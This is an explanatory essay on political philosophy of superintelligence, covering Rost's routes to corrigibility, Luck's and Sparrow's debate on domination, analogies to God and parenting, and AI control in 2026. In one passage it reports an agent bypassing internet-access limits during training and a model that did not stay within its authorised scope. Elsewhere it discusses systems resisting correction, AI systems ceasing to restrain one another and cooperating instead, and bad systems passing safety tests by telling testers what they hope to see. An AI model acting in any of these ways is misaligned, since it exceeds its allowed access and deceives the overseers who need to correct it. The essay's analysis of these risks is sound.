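### Whether a system would accept correction

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, including shutdown and changes to its goals, even when it has incentives to resist. Rost considers corrigibility the most important requirement for a superintelligence with authority, and also the most paradoxical, because the system would have to accept constraints it could overcome.

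Rost describes three routes to corrigibility. In the first, the system genuinely values accepting correction. Rost argues that this only restates the unsolved alignment problem, which is how to give AI systems the goals people want them to have.

The second route is to design constraints that the system cannot get around, however intelligent it is. Researchers are working on this, but nobody has demonstrated a solution for systems far more capable than humans. The tools Rost cites are still partial. Researchers can identify individual features inside large models but cannot explain the models' decisions, and weaker supervisors can oversee stronger models to some extent. Rost adds that the field is moving quickly and that some of these problems may prove easier than they look.

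On the third route, the system simply lacks the ability to get around its constraints, which Rost's assumption about its capability rules out.

Rost also mentions a possible fourth route, in which the system concludes on its own that it should accept correction, because keeping people's trust helps it govern well. This route may be only a version of the first. It also seems less secure, since a system that accepted shutdown because trust was useful might stop accepting it once trust was no longer useful.

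The first and fourth routes rely on goodwill, so republicans could accept only the second and third. Rost's objection to the third isn't quite conclusive, because a system can be far better than people at nearly everything and still be unable to do some things. No amount of intelligence can break a properly used one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message, though a system might persuade someone to reveal the key. If engineers found a constraint that held in the same way, the capability gap would remain, but the system would no longer fit the bare case, in which it is assumed to be able to disable any network.

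Rost classes the failure of corrigibility as contingent, meaning that it depends on the present limits of technology and could in principle go away. That classification is open to dispute. Human history is not very encouraging. Cincinnatus, made dictator by the Romans in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis and resigned within sixteen days. But Rost notes that emergency powers have tended to expand and persist wherever the pressures that made such men step down weakened.

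### Several systems

Rost assumes a single AI system. Several systems with different objectives might be able to check one another. Rost suggests that any workable proposal would need such an arrangement, but does not test the idea. Rost expects it to help most with the danger that everything depends on one system.

If AI systems restrained one another, people might be protected like villagers in a valley between two rival kingdoms. Each king leaves the villagers alone because the other would go to war over the valley, and on Pettit's definition this risk of war reduces domination. But the villagers don't control the rivalry. If the two royal families became allies by marriage, the protection would end without anyone consulting the villagers. AI systems that had restrained one another might likewise come to gain more by cooperating.

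People would have more control if they could choose which system to use. A tenant can hire a lawyer much cleverer than he is to oppose his landlord's lawyer, and can dismiss her if she works against him. People would need similar power over whichever system they chose. Having several systems might make that easier, since a second system could help them remove the first, but they would still depend on the second system's willingness to help.

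### Control in 2026

People can still stop existing AI systems. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. After an agent got around limits on its internet access during a training run in September, the company stopped the run and said it would pause other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

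Governments also have some control. In 2026 the European Commission gained the power under the EU's AI Act to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market.

None of this amounts to popular control in Kolodny's sense. OpenAI's managers decided on the pauses, and the public could not order or prolong them. Europeans can influence the Commission through their governments and the European Parliament, but the Commission has power only over their own market. A Kenyan nurse whose hospital depends on computers that an AI system could disable has no vote at OpenAI or in the EU.

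## Whether a good superior would be bad for us

Suppose a vast gap in capability does subordinate people to an AI system, but the system is wise and kind and would interfere with them only for excellent reasons. Sparrow thinks even this would be a disaster, because people would have lost their freedom. Luck replies that losing some freedom to the right sort of superior might not be so bad.

Luck compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People accept the risk of a fatal crash because the best outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they could refuse to board without asking about the odds, unless staying behind was worse. On Sparrow's view, building a superintelligence is like boarding that second flight, because the best outcome is that humans become the pets of a friendly system. Apple co-founder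 Steve Wozniak was more cheerful about the prospect, saying in 2015 that people "want to be the family pet".

### The argument from God

Luck condenses Sparrow's argument into three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
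4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck then applies Sparrow's argument to God. Like the system, God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could control how. So if the argument is sound, people should want God not to exist.

This is a claim about what to hope for, so it concerns atheists as well as believers. Luck calls anyone who wants God to exist a pro-theist, whether or not they think God exists. His argument assumes very little about God, who only has to be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly system, and may never have intervened in the world. A God who could do anything to people but leaves them alone is very close to the bare case of a gap in capability and nothing else.

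Luck makes the comparison partly because philosophers of religion have spent well over a thousand years thinking about an agent far superior to people. Luck also cites Pettit's 1997 remark that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republican state Pettit had described. Luck suggests that Pettit may therefore trust such beings more than Sparrow does, but grants that Pettit may only have been stressing how hard the task is for humans. The second reading seems more likely, because Pettit was doubting whether humans are good enough to sustain a republic, not recommending that they live under better beings.

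A pro-theist impressed by Sparrow's argument needs to find a relevant difference between God and the machine. God is perfectly good, but Sparrow holds that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Pettit, whom Luck quotes, similarly says that a paternalist who overrides your view of your interests in favour of his own is imposing his will on you, even if his view is better. God might consult people before doing anything drastic, but they could no more overthrow God than they could overthrow a superintelligence.

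God's inability to want evil doesn't separate the two cases, since Luck denies that such a limit stops either God or a machine from being an agent. People couldn't look God in the eye as an equal either. Since none of the proposed differences works, the pro-theist has to reject a premise. Luck suggests rejecting the first, at least if it means that people should want to be completely free.

An easier way out depends on what "should want" means. The parents of a newborn should want to sleep through the night, but they should want even more for someone to feed the baby. If people should want freedom in this sense, as one good among several, Sparrow's argument shows only that a friendly superintelligence would be bad in one respect. The parallel argument shows the same about God's existence, so a pro-theist can accept every premise and still want God to exist. Sparrow's wording fits this reading.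 He says that a concern for freedom gives people "strong reason" to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, but a stronger reason could outweigh that one.

### Accepting the conclusion about God

A republican could agree that God would be a master. *Divine domination* (2025) argues that an all-powerful, sovereign God would dominate human beings and that the relationship would be unjust, and presents this as a problem for believers. Believers themselves often use the language of slavery, as in the names Abdullah, Obadiah and Theodoulos, which all mean "slave of God".

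The article also denies that benefits would make the relationship just. In its example, a man in the American South before the Civil War finds an abandoned Black child and raises her as his slave. He is gentle with her and knows that a crueller master might capture her if he freed her. She may have the best life she could reasonably hope for, but his mastery over her is still unjust.

Luck's argument won't persuade a republican who accepts all this. It will persuade only people who are more confident that God's existence would be welcome than that domination is always bad.

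Luck's last example, which does not depend on religion, is an alien civilisation so advanced that it could interfere in human choices whenever it wanted, but so benevolent and intelligent that it would do so only when that was right. Luck thinks it would be suspect, and very human-centred, to wish that no such civilisation existed.

Wishing that the aliens did not exist would indeed be nasty, but mainly because they have lives of their own. Someone can be glad that they exist and still prefer them to be out of reach, just as a woman can be fond of her rich uncle and prefer not to live in a house he owns. This preference makes little sense for God, whose power is usually thought essential to being God, but it makes good sense for an AI system, because engineers choose what to build. They could build a medical system with no means of disabling a government's computers. So people who welcome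 God or the aliens need not welcome a machine's power over them if they could have the machine's benefits without it.

### The two futures

Luck also argues that people should sometimes want a superior that can overrule them. In the first of two imagined futures, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence that can't act against human interests. With its help, people invent technologies that transform them, and despite its efforts they become decadent. To protect their endlessly luxurious lives, they attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. Humanity eventually destroys or dominates all other sentient life.

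The second future is the same until humanity decides to attack. This time the system can act against human interests when appropriate, and it prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the system dominates people. He concludes that people should want a system that never acts against their interests for the wrong reasons, rather than one that never acts against their interests at all.

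Luck argues that people should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom. People would be maximally free if nobody could interfere in their choices except under their control. Optimal freedom is the most they can have while a superior is able to step in whenever that is right. Luck counts the loss of freedom against stepping in, so preventing harm isn't always enough to justify intervening. It would be wrong to stop a father from scolding his child slightly too harshly, but right to stop him from burning the child with a cigarette.

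Luck admits that the second future isn't better for humanity in terms of the interests people have at the time. It is better mainly because the aliens survive. The two futures therefore show at most that people should accept a superior for the sake of others, not that people would lose nothing by having one.

The example also justifies much less power than a superintelligence would have. To prevent the attack, the system needs control over interstellar weapons, or perhaps only a veto on launching them. It doesn't need the power to empty someone's bank account or decide an election in Peru. Luck could reply that nobody can list all the atrocities that people might commit with future technologies, so only a general power would be sure to stop them. That is a reasonable point, but preventing a few terrible acts this way would expose people to interference in everything they do.

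Luck says that the right superior would give people optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible. On Pettit's theory, this would not amount to much freedom. A system that can stop an interstellar war can presumably also close a newspaper, and journalists would depend on its will even if it never closed one. Luck points out that non-domination comes in degrees for Pettit, but a good system and a bad one with the same uncontrolled power would dominate people to the same degree. Optimal freedom is closer to Berlin's idea of freedom as non-interference, with an exception for atrocities.

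Luck's two futures are also an awkward defence of the bare case, in which the system interferes with no one. If the system would step in to prevent an atrocity, people gain some protection. If it wouldn't, they are in its power without the benefit that made the second future better.

### Parents and children

Gheaus (2020) argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that nobody can raise children well without some power to dominate them. Luck uses this to show that it is quite ordinary to want somebody to be less than fully free.

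Young children can't authorise or control adults' power over them, so Gheaus says that adults dominate children when their power fails to track the children's interests. A father might, for example, take his daughter to a museum he likes when the swimming pool would have been better for her. Other adults could prevent all such decisions only by monitoring him constantly, which would destroy the intimacy that children need. Children therefore have an interest in living with people who could put their own wishes first with impunity, though not in those people actually doing so.

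Luck infers that domination is sometimes permissible and that people should object only when someone wrongly dominates them. Gheaus, however, thinks that republicans should find even this permissible domination objectionable and regrettable, although other considerations outweigh the objection. It would be better if children could have intimacy without anyone dominating them. Gheaus's conclusion fits the view that freedom is one good among several better than it fits Luck's suggestion that people should not want to be fully free.

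Gheaus also wants to reduce parents' power. Parents would lose the right to keep other caring adults out of a child's life unless excluding them served the child's interests. Gheaus suggests compulsory early day care and a secular form of godparenting, so that a child whose parents failed her could turn to someone else she knew well. Gheaus rejects relying on parents' virtue, partly because republicans don't normally accept voluntary restraint as a safeguard. If people had to rely on the goodness of a single superintelligence, it would have the kind of monopoly Gheaus wants to break up.

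The most obvious difference between the two cases is that children grow up. A girl who can't choose her own bedtime at six can move abroad at twenty, and Gheaus thinks that those who raise her should give her more freedom of choice as she grows. Humanity might also become wiser, but the gap might not close, because the system could improve too.

However, guardianship can be justified even when it is permanent. Some adults need a guardian for life because an illness or injury has left them unable to make decisions, and few people think that guardianship wrongs them. Their need justifies it, so the question is whether humanity needs a guardian. Luck says he isn't arguing that humans are too immature to govern themselves. Without that claim, the example of parents shows that domination can be justified, but gives no reason to think that a superintelligence's domination of competent adults would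 be.

Parents also need discretion because they feed, comfort and teach their children. A system that left everyone alone would have far more power than any parent but would do none of this work.

### Recognising a good superior

Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of superior, and he allows that developing one might be very bad. He claims only that, if it were the right kind, the loss of freedom would not be what made developing it bad. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reply that the idea of being "rightly dominated" is highly problematic if people understand how the system works, and even more so if they don't.

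In Luck's second future, people want to attack because they are afraid, so when the system stops them, they may well think it has turned against them. A hostile system might also disable humanity's weapons to leave people defenceless, so they could not tell from this act alone whether the system was good or hostile.

*Divine domination* raises a similar problem about God. Someone who cares about two children may still take something from one because the other needs it, so a superior can be benevolent towards a person and still act against her interests. If people also can't understand the superior's reasons, they can predict little about what it will do to them from knowing that it is benevolent.

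Safety tests might not help much. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 out of every 100 systems engineers could build would be good. All 80 pass the tests, but so do 15 of the 20 bad ones, because they can work out what the testers hope to see. A system that passes then has an 84% chance of being good (80 out of 95), barely higher than the 80% chance before testing.

This is a reason not to trust a system that seems good. It doesn't refute Luck's conditional claim, because it gives no reason to think a truly good superior would be bad for people. But it makes the claim much less useful to anyone deciding whether to build a superintelligence.

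### Three verdicts

Suppose that a government could build a system that would cure most cancers, but that the system would be vastly more capable than any human institution. The government could reach one of three verdicts about people's standing:

- The gap would subordinate nobody, so there would be no loss of standing to weigh against the cures.
- The gap would subordinate people, which would be a real loss, but the cures could outweigh it.
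- The gap would subordinate people, and no benefit could justify that.

Luck thinks the loss is real but that benefits can outweigh it. He accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them less free, but hopes he would not begrudge its existence if it were the right kind of agent. At times he comes close to saying that rightful domination leaves people nothing to complain about. He writes about freedom, not rank, so we can only infer that he would treat inferiority the same way.

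Sparrow often sounds as if he thinks nothing could justify subordination. He calls the arrival of a superintelligence "disastrous for humanity" even if it is friendly. He also says one might expect anyone who believes AI could cause human extinction to want the world to condemn and ban its development, as it does with chemical and biological weapons. Most people who write about the danger try to make AI friendly instead.

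However, Sparrow's case for halting research depends on a real risk that it will lead to superintelligence, and he says he struggles to form an opinion about whether that risk exists. He also allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI system's pets in some circumstances. So he too seems to think that benefits could outweigh the loss, though they would have to be far greater than Luck would require. This is an inference, since Sparrow doesn't discuss the three verdicts.

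Kolodny's claims against inferiority concern only inferiority to other natural individuals, so an AI system that nobody directs would not subordinate anyone. If a few people controlled the system, however, everyone else could be inferior to them. This is also an inference, because Kolodny isn't writing about AI.

It is less clear whether Kolodny thinks benefits could outweigh such a claim. In his 2025 replies, he says that a policy that defies the will of the people would be undemocratic but might still be what representatives should pursue "on balance". Because he defends democracy largely as a way of avoiding inferiority, this suggests that other considerations can sometimes outweigh claims against inferiority. But he is discussing policies adopted by elected representatives, and it might take much more to justify giving a few people permanent control of a superintelligence.

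None of the three philosophers clearly holds that subordination can never be justified, but one can argue for that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes domination as an unjust or morally illegitimate form of power. Someone who accepts this description and believes that people must never directly bring about an injustice, whatever the consequences, would have to refuse to build the system. *Divine domination* applies the same reasoning to God. If such a ban is correct, it would have been better for God not to create human beings than to create and dominate them. If it isn't, creating them may have been right on balance but was still "morally tragic".

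An absolute ban is very hard to defend when the superior would leave everyone alone. Suppose that an asteroid will kill everyone in ten years and that only a superintelligence could deflect it. If people refused to build one, they would keep their independence for ten years and then die. If that would be a mistake, some benefits can outweigh subordination, and the disagreement between Luck and Sparrow is about how large those benefits must be. But if a much weaker system could deflect the asteroid, or if people could reliably dismantle the superintelligence afterwards, they would have no good reason to accept a permanent superior, however kind.
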